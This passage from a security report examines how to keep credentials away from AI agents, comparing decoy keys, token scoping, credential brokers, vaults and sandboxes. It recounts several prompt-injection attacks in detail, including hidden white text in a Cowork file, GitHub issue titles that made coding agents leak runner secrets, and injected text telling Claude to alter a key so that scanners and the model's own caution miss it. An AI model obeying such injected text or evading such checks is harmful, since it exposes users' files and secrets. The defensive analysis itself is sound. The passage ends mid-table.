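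Decoys work particularly well against the theft of stored secrets. If an injection tells an agent to find every API key in the drive, the agent will collect the decoy with the rest, because it can't tell the decoy from a real key. Suppose the attacker tries the decoy at minute 22 and first uses a real key at minute 23, and the alarm causes the company's software to cancel the real keys at minute 24. He then has one minute to use them instead of almost 30 days. These times are again illustrative, and he would gain a little more time if he tried a real key first.

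The alarm goes off only when someone uses the decoy. An attacker who has stolen the keys but not yet tried them won't trigger it, nor will one who wanted the contract rather than the password. A careful attacker may also recognise a decoy from its name or location. An over-helpful agent might cause a false alarm by trying the decoy key itself when another login fails, though this would usefully reveal that the agent does so.

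Anthropic used a related method after the phishing exercise in which Claude sent out a colleague's cloud credentials. Staff had shared the working prompt in the company's internal Slack, then realised that some internal agents read Slack. They added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, so that they could tell if an agent had read the prompt. A decoy credential is instead used to detect attempts to log in with a stolen key.

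### Whether narrow permissions underestimate the model

Anthropic argues against relying on narrowly scoped tokens because this assumes that designers know what Claude can't do with limited access, an assumption that gets weaker as Claude becomes more capable. In an earlier version of Anthropic's hosted agents, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker who obtained those credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic responded by putting the credentials where that code could not reach them.

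The objection is strong because people often misjudge what a permission allows. At Klue, an attacker obtained customers' Salesforce tokens through permission to change source code, which seems unrelated to customer records. In Miggo Security's demonstration, Gemini disclosed a summary of private meetings through its permission to create calendar events, which seems harmless. A more capable model, or an attacker assisted by one, will find more unexpected ways to use permissions.

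Narrow scope still limits the harm, because the service enforces it. If the accounting system rejects every request to change bank details made with the invoice agent's token, it does so however capable the model is. A more capable model could do more with the operations that the token does permit. The agent could still put a false account number in a draft bill, and the person approving the draft might not notice. The company therefore has to consider what the permitted operations can achieve together, which is fairly quick for an agent that only creates drafts.

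Anthropic's own Cowork product gives each session a token with reduced permissions. Anthropic also observes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. Its objection is therefore best read as a warning that narrow permissions don't justify leaving a token within the agent's reach.

Tokens still need narrow permissions even when they are hidden from the agent. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after moving credentials into their company's vault. The score for finding a credential in the agent's environment fell from 20 to 4, but the score for a connector with excessive privileges fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements by people who sell the vault, and they rank priorities rather than measure probabilities. But the sellers had no commercial reason to understate the vault's benefit,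 and the smaller drop makes sense because a vault doesn't change what the provider allows a valid token to do.

### Whether an agent should have its own identity

A token with narrow permissions must also identify someone, and specialists disagree about whether that should be the user or the agent. Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the token identifies only the employee, so the accounting system can't tell the agent's requests from the employee's. With delegation, the token identifies the employee as its subject and the agent as the party acting for them.

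An agent that inherits its user's permissions can't open a file that the user can't open, so a junior employee doesn't gain access to payroll by asking the agent for it. Kenney and colleagues prefer a separate OAuth grant for each user over a shared administrator token, and report that OWASP also recommends running tools in the user's context. But the user's permissions are usually far broader than the task requires. A finance director's agent, for example, would have all of the director's access even when it only needed to enter one invoice.

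An agent with its own identity can have permissions that fit its job. The company can switch it off without locking out the employee, and can find its actions in the records. But one agent often serves many people. If it has enough access to help all of them, any one of them may be able to use it to reach another's files. The agent is then a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

Delegation can combine the better parts of both, provided the service grants only what the employee *and* the agent are each allowed to do. The token makes that rule possible but doesn't enforce it. When one agent passes work to another, the token can also record the earlier agents, but only for information. Jones and colleagues say that a service must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor.

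Anthropic thinks the answer may be a blend of the two kinds of identity. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's key store, and the company or user can revoke the session's token without revoking those credentials. But neither kind of identity shows whether a supplier's PDF prompted a request.

Standards for AI agent identity and authorization are still incomplete. In May 2026 Anthropic referred readers to a project on the subject at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), while still calling for common identity standards across the industry. Companies can already use the delegation fields in RFC 8693, but services that accept them may name agents differently or apply different rules.

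MCP has made faster progress on the narrower problem of how a client knows which authorization server it is dealing with. An agent connected to many services may use many of these servers, and a malicious one could trick the client into handing over credentials meant for another. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that clients must now check the issuer's name when an authorization response includes it, and that a client's credentials are tied only to the authorization server that issued them. Anthropic announced support for this revision of MCP on the day of its release, 28 July 2026, and said it was still rolling out that support across its products.

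*Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, draft of June 2025) proposed additions to RFC 9700, the existing OAuth security guide, to cover threats discovered since its publication. Connectors that a company built to the original guide may therefore lack protection against those threats.

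## Credential brokers that keep secrets out of the agent's reach

A thief who copies a five-minute token can use it until it expires. A credential broker is meant to prevent the copying. It is a trusted component outside the agent's reach that holds the credential and adds it to a request after the request has left the agent. The agent then has no token to send, even if the text in a supplier's PDF persuades it to try.

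### One request through a broker

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype in which the agent asks for an operation and a broker carries it out. If the invoice agent used it to create a draft bill, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The agent opens a session with the broker and asks for permission to create draft bills in the accounting system. The broker's policy allows this, refuses it or requires further approval. If the policy allows it, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only within that session.
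2. The agent sends the handle and the contents of the bill, without a password or token.
3. The broker checks that the session is active, that the handle hasn't expired, that the request isn't a replay of an earlier one and that the agent is within its quota.
4. The broker compares the destination and type of request with what the permission covers. It rejects any login header that the agent has added itself, and checks that the bill has the expected structure.
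5. The broker fetches the accounting token, adds it to the request and forwards it.
6. The accounting system replies. The broker removes any credentials from the reply, records the transaction and gives the agent the result, such as the number of the new draft.

The token never enters the context, so the chat history, the request logs and the agent's memory contain no copy of it.

In the first step, the agent requests its own permissions, and hidden text can influence that request. Jin and colleagues assume that an attacker will try this, so the policy has to be strict. A broker that approved every request would hide the token but restrict nothing. With a strict policy, the broker can permit less than the token does. For example, if the accounting system offers only one broad scope, the broker can still refuse every request except the one that creates a draft.

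### Adding a credential to ordinary traffic

In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic describes two ways to build a broker. In the first, the developer gives the agent a custom tool, and a service outside the agent's environment makes the authenticated call. This suits the invoice agent, which needs only a few operations.

A coding agent runs many existing programs that were written to contact services directly. For these, the developer can route the sandbox's traffic through a proxy that inserts the credential. Most of this traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request, change it and encrypt it again. The developer must set up the programs in the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate, and whoever runs the proxy can read everything that passes through it.

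Many programs also will not start without a token. The usual solution is a placeholder, a meaningless string that the proxy replaces with the real secret. Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, gives an example for agents on Google's Gemini API, in which GitHub's command-line program runs with the token "dummy". Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, uses a similar placeholder in its sandboxes. Its proxy does not insert credentials into unencrypted HTTP requests, because anyone on the network path could read them.

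### Why a credential needs a fixed destination

If a broker added the accounting token to every outgoing request, an attacker could steal the token without the agent seeing it. The attacker would put an instruction in the PDF to fetch a page from his server. When the agent made the request, the broker would attach the token, and the attacker could read it in his server's log. This would make the broker a confused deputy. The broker therefore has to send each credential only to the hosts that should receive it.

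Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains how developers control where the secret behind a placeholder credential can be sent in Managed Agents, the company's hosted agent service. They can list the permitted hosts, which Anthropic strongly recommends, or choose "unrestricted", which leaves the sandbox's network policy as Anthropic's only limit on where the secret can go. According to the security company Pluto Security, that policy allowed full internet access by default in April 2026. If a developer combined "unrestricted" with that default, the broker would send the secret to any server named in an injected instruction.

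The broker should also control where in the request the secret appears. Suppose a token can be sent only to GitHub, and a hijacked agent writes a public GitHub comment containing the token's placeholder. If the proxy replaces placeholders in the request body, it will publish the real token in that comment, even though the request went to an approved host. Anthropic lets developers restrict replacement to the request's headers, and warns that the body is more exposed because agents often build it from the content they are working with. The default is to replace placeholders in both the headers and the body.

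*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a stricter open-source design. Its proxy inserts a secret into one named header, only for exactly matching hosts, and blocks the placeholder or the real value anywhere else in traffic it can read. The proxy also looks up each host name once and connects to the address it checked. This prevents DNS rebinding, in which an attacker who controls a domain makes it point to a harmless address when the proxy checks it and a different one when the proxy connects. For SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine, Jin and colleagues have the broker compare the server's cryptographic key with one recorded in advance, because a matching host name doesn't prove that it is the right server.

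### The vault in Anthropic's Managed Agents

The first version of Managed Agents kept credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic then moved the software that calls the model and passes on its tool requests out of the container, which became a disposable place to run code. It also moved OAuth tokens for MCP servers to a vault, a separate store for secrets.

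When Claude calls an MCP tool, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses that token to find the right credential in the vault, then calls the outside service itself. The credential never reaches the model or the software around it. If the developer has supplied a refresh token, Anthropic also renews the access token, so neither token has to enter the sandbox.

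In April 2026, Pluto Security ran commands inside the sandbox to see what an attacker could find. Environment variables, mounted files and the system prompt were all readable, so the vault did not protect keys stored in any of those places. The researchers could also read a token that identified the sandbox to Anthropic's proxy for outgoing traffic and listed the hosts the sandbox was allowed to reach. When they tried to use the token from a different container, the proxy rejected it. A brokered agent always needs some way to identify itself, and this token was a good one because it did not work elsewhere.

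At the time of Pluto's examination, vaults held only credentials for MCP servers. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* later announced vault storage for environment variables, so that command-line programs could use a placeholder too.

### Whether sandbox code can read the Git token

For Git, the program developers use to copy and update code repositories, Anthropic says it uses each repository's access token to copy the repository when the sandbox starts, then wires the token "into the local git remote". Claude can then fetch and send changes without handling the token.

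That description leaves open whether code in the sandbox can read the token. A Git remote is the saved address of the main copy of a repository. Developers sometimes put a token inside that address, and Git then stores it in an ordinary text file that any program in the sandbox could read. An agent could therefore print a token it never needs to handle. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an April 2026 review by hi120ki, takes the phrase to mean that the token is embedded in the local remote, yet concludes that code in the sandbox cannot reach any credentials. The two claims can't both be true if "embedded" has its usual meaning.

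The official documentation does not settle whether a program inside the sandbox can read the token. In *Accessing GitHub* (November 2026 copy), Anthropic promises that its interface never returns the token in a response, but that protects the token only from someone querying the service.

The clearest answer is in *Managed Agents*, a reference file that appears to be Anthropic's own but is a weaker source because it circulates in a third party's software package. It states that a proxy on Anthropic's side adds the token to Git requests after they leave the sandbox, so the token is never in the container and code there cannot read it. This would be the same design as for the other credentials, and it is probably how the service now works. But Anthropic doesn't confirm it in its public documentation, and Pluto Security reports no test of it.

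A company can check the obvious places for a leaked token by connecting a test repository with a throwaway token and having the agent print the remote's address and Git's settings. If the token appears, the agent can read it. Not finding it is some evidence that the token is out of reach, but weaker, since it might be stored somewhere else. Until Anthropic documents how the token is handled, a prudent company would supply one that works for only a single repository.

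### OpenAI's version

OpenAI offers a very similar vault in its Agents API, a service for running hosted agents. For connections to MCP servers, OpenAI itself adds the credential. For other requests, the sandbox holds a placeholder in a variable, so printing the variable shows only the placeholder. The two companies' placeholder credentials differ mainly in their settings.

| | Anthropic's Managed Agents | OpenAI's Agents API |
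|---|---|---|
| Hosts that can receive the secret | Those on a list, or any host the sandbox can reach if the developer chooses "unrestricted" | Exact host names on a list, over HTTPS only |
| Part of the request | Headers, body or both, with both as the default | A header, according to OpenAI's instructions |
| Replacing a secret | Running sessions start using the new one | Only new sessions use the new one |

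OpenAI keeps one list of the hosts that the sandbox may contact and another of the hosts that may receive a particular secret. A coding agent might need to download packages from one site and log in to another, and there is no reason to send the second site's token to the first.

The difference in how secrets are replaced matters after a leak. With OpenAI's vault, a company has to start a new session for the agent to use a replacement key. OpenAI also warns that deleting a credential from the vault doesn't cancel it at the service that issued it or stop a running session, so the company has to do both itself.

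Neither placeholder works when a program needs the secret for a calculation. Requests to Amazon's cloud, for example, must be signed with the key, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a key in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the whole operation. Jin and colleagues do the same with SSH. Their broker runs an approved command on the remote machine, because an agent that could freely request signatures could do most of what the key allows without holding it.

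### Testing a broker

The best-documented test of such a product comes from employees of the company that sells it. Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault on 27 September 2026, using the company's account. In each of two experiments, code in the product's sandbox had access to one connector, and the researchers wrote down the expected result of every probe before running it.

One experiment used a GitHub connector. As a positive control, the code requested the logged-in user's details from GitHub without supplying a login header, and GitHub returned them. This showed that the vault was adding a working credential. The control was needed because a sandbox with no network connection could have passed every other probe.

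The negative controls checked whether the credential was sent anywhere else. The code contacted echo services, websites that return a copy of each request they receive, and found no login header or token in the copies. It also contacted OpenAI's API, which responded that the request had no credentials. In the sandbox itself, none of the 20 environment variables contained a secret, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed. The code also requested the credentials that cloud providers issue to their own machines, but those requests timed out.

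All 16 probes met their security expectations. The other experiment's connector, for the economic database FRED, did not work. FRED requires its key in the web address, but the vault was configured to send it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a failure of function because nothing had leaked. They use it to show that keeping credentials in one place does not ensure that they are set up correctly.

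The FRED failure also weakens part of the security result. No request ever authenticated, so there is no evidence that the vault was adding the FRED credential to any request. An echo service's reply without the credential is therefore weaker evidence that the vault protected it. The GitHub experiment doesn't have this problem, but it included only two echo services and one unrelated interface.

The seller ran sixteen probes in a single small study, which is enough to show that the basic mechanism worked at the time but not how often it fails. The researchers ran fixed code and did not try to manipulate a model, so the system was not tested under attack. They name a test with an established injection benchmark as the most valuable next step.

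Kenney and colleagues also list several cases they did not test, including some where a broker is most likely to fail. One is a service that redirects a request to another address. If the broker follows the redirect with the credential still attached, the new host receives the credential. Another is OAuth refresh, in which the broker sends a long-lived refresh token to an address to renew access. An attacker who could change that address would capture the refresh token, which is more valuable than the access token. Anthropic prevents this change by fixing the address when the developer creates the credential. They also did not test DNS rebinding or an approved destination that an attacker has compromised.

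### What the vault's makers think it changes

Kenney and colleagues scored each threat by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum score is 25.

| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
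| Connector with excessive privileges | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The experiments support only some of these judgements. The probes bear directly on credentials in the environment and credentials sent to the wrong host. The fall from 25 to 4 for pasted secrets is harder to accept. A vault removes the reason to paste a key into the chat, but an employee in a hurry can still do it, and the vault won't detect it. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate software that detects and blocks keys in chat messages, and the low score seems justified only if that software is also in place.

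A broker also doesn't protect existing copies of a key, so a company can install one and still leave the same key in a file the agent reads. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials scattered through start-up scripts, settings files and project folders. The design moves all of them into a separate container beside each agent. When Ghosh's system copies a project into the sandbox, it also leaves out files that usually contain credentials, such as SSH keys.

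### What a hijacked agent can still do

An agent that can't see the accounting token can still use it through the broker. If hidden text causes the invoice agent to create a draft bill with the attacker's account number, the request comes from a valid session, goes to the right host and has the right structure, so the broker adds the token and forwards the request. *Caging the Agents* notes that the attacker gains access to the proxy's interface but not to the raw credentials.

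That is still a large improvement for the company. The attacker can act only through the agent, and only until its session ends, and he has to get past any limits the broker sets. The design in *Caging the Agents*, for example, limits the number of requests and the amount of data in each. But a broker would not have stopped an attack like the one on Superhuman, which needed no token.

A broker also can't protect secrets stored in documents. If the invoice agent opens a spreadsheet containing a bank password, the broker can't recognise the password, because nobody put it in the vault. Zenity's attack on ChatGPT would have worked just as well if a broker had held the Google Drive token.

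### Secrets that come back in the reply

A broker controls outgoing requests, but a service's reply can also contain a secret. Some services repeat the request they received on a debugging page or in an error message. If an approved service does this, the reply brings the broker's credential into the agent's context.

Kenney and colleagues' echo services don't test this risk. None of them was the connector's approved host, so the vault wasn't expected to send them the credential. Testing it would require an approved host that repeats the login header.

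Ghosh's broker and Jin and colleagues' broker both remove the credential from the service's replies, which should catch a plain copy. A filter that searches only for the exact value would miss a copy that the service had encoded or split in two, just as Rahman and Kim's exact-match guard missed an encoded token. Keeping debugging pages off the list of permitted paths is therefore better than relying on the filter.

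New credentials are harder for a broker to hide, because it has never seen them. Some services exchange a long-lived key for a temporary session token. Anthropic warns that its proxy replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so if a program in the sandbox makes this exchange, the new token arrives there in readable form. The company advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the new token in the vault. A hijacked agent could also obtain a readable credential by asking a service to create a new API key, if the original token and the broker both permit it. Hiding the original token doesn't prevent this, but a short list of permitted operations that excludes key creation does.

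### The broker as a target

Moving all credentials into one store protects them from the agents but gives attackers a single place to attack. Jin and colleagues call their own broker a "high-value target" and propose running its most sensitive parts in a hardware-protected area of the processor. The breach at Composio, which held credentials for other companies' agents, shows how much can leak at once. Kenney and colleagues cite an earlier case from June 2024, when the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications and advised them to replace their keys.

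Concentrating credentials in one store is usually still worthwhile, because a company can watch that store closely and replace its contents quickly, which it can't do with keys scattered over hundreds of laptops and chat logs. But the broker has to be well built. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products held up, while a proxy it had written itself failed. A company without a strong security team is better off using an existing proxy than writing its own. Envoy, a widely used proxy, has a feature for inserting credentials.

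An attacker who can get permission to use a vault may not need to break into it. In April 2026, hi120ki found a warning in Anthropic's console that a stored credential was available to everyone with API access to the same workspace. In an example from hi120ki's review, Bob starts an agent session with Alice's vault instead of his own and can then read and change her Notion documents without ever seeing her token. hi120ki recommends keeping ordinary users out of the console and having the company's own application choose the vault that belongs to the logged-in user.

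The same applies to the API key a company uses to start its agents. Pluto Security found that one key gave access to every agent, session and event log in a workspace. An attacker who stole it could start a session, attach any vault in the workspace and have the broker log him in.

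## Sandboxing tools and controlling network traffic

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent's code can reach. Unlike a broker, it can protect a key that a developer left in a project folder and forgot, as long as the key is outside the sandbox.

### What a sandbox has to restrict

A coding agent has to read and change its project folder, but it seldom needs the rest of the user's home directory. Many command-line programs keep their keys there, so a good sandbox hides those files.

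Environment variables need a separate rule, because a program normally passes a copy of them to every program it starts. If the software around the model holds an API key in its environment, each command the agent runs inherits the key unless the sandbox removes it first. The sandbox should also hide other processes, because on many systems one program can read the environment or memory of another running under the same user account. The agent could then still take the key from the software that launched it.

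A cloud server can usually also get credentials over the network by requesting them from a metadata address, which works only from inside that server. Cloud providers offer this so that developers don't have to store keys on the server, but any program there can make the same request, including one that an injected instruction told the agent to run. The sandbox has to block this address even though the traffic looks local.

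For other outgoing traffic, the usual control is an egress allow-list, which names the only destinations the sandbox may send data to. Such a list stopped every reworded attack in Rahman and Kim's experiment. It should also cover host name lookups, because a lookup can carry data to a server the attacker runs.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. As Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation, an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's SSH keys, and one that could write anywhere on the disk could tamper with the system to give itself network access.

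Some ways of enforcing these limits are stronger than others. A developer can set an environment variable to direct programs' traffic through a filtering proxy, but a program can ignore the variable and connect directly. A rule in the kernel, the core of the operating system, applies whatever the program does. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scoring scheme from March 2026 that rates enforcement from 0 to 4. The proxy setting scores 1, software that the program can't bypass but an operator could reconfigure scores 2, and the kernel rule scores 3.

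### Three sandboxes at Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic compared the sandboxes in three of its products. Willison (2026) welcomed the comparison because makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for him to know how much to trust them.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session and cannot reach the user's computer. The container uses gVisor, software that handles most of a program's requests to the operating system, so the program has little direct contact with the server's kernel. An injected instruction can do little damage there, but Claude also can't work on a folder on the user's disk. Most of Anthropic's security work on this product went into protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another.

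Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine and at first asked for permission before every write, command and network request. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox enforced by the operating system, in which commands can read files, write only inside the project folder and use the network only where the user has allowed it. Claude could then run most commands without asking, which cut permission requests by 84%.

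Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe, so its code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, files and processes. The only user files visible inside are those in the folder the user has chosen and in Claude's settings folder. The user can make the chosen folder read-only, or let Claude change files without deleting them. A link inside the permitted folder can point to a file elsewhere, so the software has to follow each link before it checks whether the path is allowed.

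| Product | Boundary | What the code can reach on the user's computer | What runs outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing | Services reached through connectors |
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox around shell commands | Files for reading, the project folder for writing | File tools, MCP servers and hooks |
| Claude Cowork | Local virtual machine | The chosen folder and Claude's settings folder | The software that calls the model, and all MCP servers |

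In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic, the tools Claude uses to read and edit files run outside it, as do MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session). On Windows, the sandbox works only if the developer runs Claude Code inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

Permission rules control the file tools instead, and Claude Code checks these rules itself, according to the University of Vermont's user guide. A developer who hides a folder from shell commands but forgets the matching permission rule may leave it open to the file-reading tool. But the software company makandra notes that the file tools do respect the sandbox's file settings, so the behaviour may have changed between versions. Setting both restrictions covers either case. Anthropic's documentation also describes running the whole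 Claude Code process inside one sandbox, which puts file tools, MCP servers and hooks behind the same boundary.

Cowork originally ran everything inside the virtual machine, including the software that calls the model and passes on its tool requests. The advantage was that nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injection or a tired user can get that process to run a command unsandboxed.

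But Cowork stopped working altogether whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the calling software out and left only code execution inside. It says this made little difference to security. It also moved out the MCP servers that run on the user's computer, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when it was updated, and sometimes had to work with other local programs, such as databases. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user installs and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. A malicious server would have the user's ordinary access to the computer, unrestricted by the virtual machine.

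A sandbox gives the invoice agent limited protection. The agent reads purchase orders and drafts bills through connectors. Those calls, and the request that a chat window sends when it displays an image, do not come from code in a sandbox. The sandbox becomes important if the agent can run code, for example to extract a table of figures from the PDF.

### The Cowork leak

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how a poisoned file could get a user's documents out of the virtual machine.

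In the demonstration, the victim connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a Word file of the kind people share on online forums. The file was disguised as a Skill, a set of instructions for Claude on how to do a particular kind of work, and contained further instructions hidden in white one-point type. An ordinary document could have carried the same text, so the attack did not depend on the file looking like a Skill.

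When the victim asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the new Skill, Claude read the hidden instructions to upload the largest available file to Anthropic's own file-storage service. The instructions included the attacker's API key for the upload. Cowork did not ask the victim to approve anything.

The virtual machine blocked almost all outside traffic, but it had to allow requests to Anthropic's API because Cowork cannot work without it. The proxy that applied the allow-list forwarded the upload because its destination was approved. Anthropic's service assigns each file to the account whose key was used to upload it, so the file went to the attacker's account, where he could ask Claude questions about it. The file contained financial figures and parts of US Social Security numbers.

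This attack leaked files but not the user's credential. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own key store, outside the virtual machine, and the only key in the malicious upload was one the attacker had supplied. A shorter-lived or better-hidden user token would therefore not have prevented the leak.

PromptArmor demonstrated the full attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a second test, Claude Opus 4.5 sent customer records out by the same route after the user uploaded a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model.

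Anthropic had told users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that this was unfair to non-programmers. The demonstration supports him, because to notice the attack, the victim would have had to expand a panel and understand the command inside it.

In its May account, Anthropic lists the leak among the risks it missed. But PromptArmor says that Johann Rehberger had reported the same flaw in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

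### The fix, and what an allowed domain permits

Anthropic fixed the leak with a second proxy, which sits inside the virtual machine and intercepts traffic to the company's API. The virtual machine receives its own token when Cowork starts a session, and the proxy forwards only requests that carry that token, so it rejects an upload made with an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender.

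The check had to happen on the user's side because a request from Cowork looks to Anthropic's servers like one from any other customer, and the attacker's key was valid. Only the virtual machine can compare the key in a request with the token it was given. Jin and colleagues' broker similarly rejects any login header that the agent adds. A proxy inside the virtual machine may be easier to tamper with than one outside, though. Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive if the agent gained full control of the machine's operating system.

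Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allow-list entry as a "capability grant" rather than as a filter on destinations, as it previously did, because allowing a domain allows every function available through it. For example, an entry meant to let Cowork call the model had also permitted uploads to any Anthropic account.

The same thing could happen to the invoice agent if it ran code in a sandbox. Many online accounting services use one web address for all their customers. If the sandbox allows that address, an attacker could use text in a supplier's PDF to give the agent the attacker's login and have it upload a contract to the attacker's account there. To prevent this, the company has to control which account the agent uses as well as which host it contacts.

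Another case involved Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages was pre-approved for the whole domain, so it could open an attacker's pages there without asking the user. An injected instruction could make Claude fetch chosen files from those pages, and the attacker could then work out the leaked data from the site's download counts. According to the flaw's official entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), this data could include files, environment variables and command output. The method resembles ZombieAgent's use of fixed addresses, and a filter that searched outgoing requests for a secret would have found nothing. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

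An allow-list can also fail if the software that enforces it has a flaw. In October 2026, the security company AIR reported that a flaw in how Vercel Sandbox handled digital certificates let agents send data outside the approved networks (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

### Which limits would have stopped the phishing test

In Anthropic's phishing test, Claude sent out an employee's Amazon cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This was a direct injection, because the employee had pasted in the phishing prompt. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A file boundary that kept Claude out of the credentials folder would have stopped the theft, and so would a network rule that blocked the outgoing request.

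Restricting which files Claude can read protects credentials better than restricting network traffic. A network rule fails if an attacker finds a way to send data out through an approved domain, as PromptArmor did, but a credential that Claude never reads can't leave by any route. Developers whose work requires those credentials can supply them through a broker.

Claude Code's default settings would have provided only half of this protection. According to makandra, sandboxed commands can by default read anything in the user's home directory, where Amazon's tools normally keep their credentials. Sending the data to an unapproved host would have triggered a request for approval, but the employee had just agreed to run the prompt and might well have approved that too. makandra calls the default configuration "fairly relaxed" and advises developers to treat the sandbox as guardrails, not as protection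 against malicious code.

A company that tightens these settings has to check how they combine. In Claude Code's sandbox, rules from different levels merge, and a rule that allows reading a path overrides one that forbids it, so a looser setting elsewhere can reopen a blocked folder. By contrast, the University of Vermont explains that users can't override an administrator's permission rule that forbids access.

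### Comment and Control

A temporary machine gives little protection against credential theft if it contains the credentials. Many software teams use GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs when something happens in a code repository. Opening an issue (a bug report or request) can start a job, and almost anyone can open an issue in a public repository. The job runs on a short-lived machine called a runner, which may receive a GitHub token, cloud credentials and keys for other services. Some teams now run a coding agent on that machine to read each new issue or proposed change.

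In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that text on GitHub could make three such agents reveal secrets from the runner. He called the attack Comment and Control, a pun on "command and control", the term for the channel an attacker uses to direct hacked computers. GitHub itself served as that channel, according to his post, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

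The three agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how each one leaked credentials. A crafted title on a proposed change led Anthropic's agent to extract credentials and publish them as a security finding or in the job's log. An issue with a misleading title and several comments led Google's agent to reveal a full API key. The researchers hid the instructions for Copilot in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display, and got past a filter on environment variables and a network firewall.

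An egress allow-list can't stop a leak like this unless it blocks GitHub, which the agent has to write to for its job. The attacker doesn't need his own server, since he can read the stolen key on a GitHub page he has access to. The attack on Anthropic's and Google's agents started as soon as he posted the text, but with Copilot, someone on the victim's side first had to assign the issue to the agent.

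Unlike the Cowork leak, this attack stole credentials that had been given to the agent's own machine. It is some of the clearest evidence that a stranger can use text to extract such credentials from widely used products, although researchers carried it out and nobody has measured how often it succeeds.

All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical and paid the researchers $100, Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of its architecture. Guan criticised the fixes, telling SecurityWeek that Google had only added warnings to the system prompt and that Anthropic had blocked one program instead of allowing only those a security review needs. He believed a modified attack would still work against Anthropic's agent, though he had not attempted a full bypass.

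Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three had published a security advisory by 15 April. Guan knew of users who had pinned their set-up to a vulnerable version, and without an advisory they had no reason to change it.

Microsoft (2026) found a related weakness in another Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action. When strangers could trigger the agent, it ran shell commands in a sandbox stripped of secret environment variables. But its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the process that held the Anthropic API key. In Microsoft's laboratory test, injected text presented the task as a compliance review and had Claude use the file tool to read that process's environment. The text also had Claude alter the key slightly before displaying it, so that it triggered neither the model's caution nor GitHub's automatic search for leaked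 keys.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking the file tool's access to the system files involved. This closed the route, but the file tool still ran outside the sandbox. An AI model had found nothing in an hour of automated testing. The researchers found the flaw after they gave the model the product's code and directed the search themselves.

Microsoft began the work after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. In one, an attacker used an issue disguised as a request for a diagnostic feature to try to make an agent add malicious code to a copy of a large project's documentation. The code would have stolen visitors' session tokens if anyone had published the change. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test what worked.

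### The August follow-up and its official records

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, another team, from the security company Novee, presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that the team attacked the companies' own repositories with their default settings, and that a single malicious issue could start an attack. The official vulnerability records support some parts of this account better than others.

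| Product | Underhill's account | Official record |
|---|---|---|
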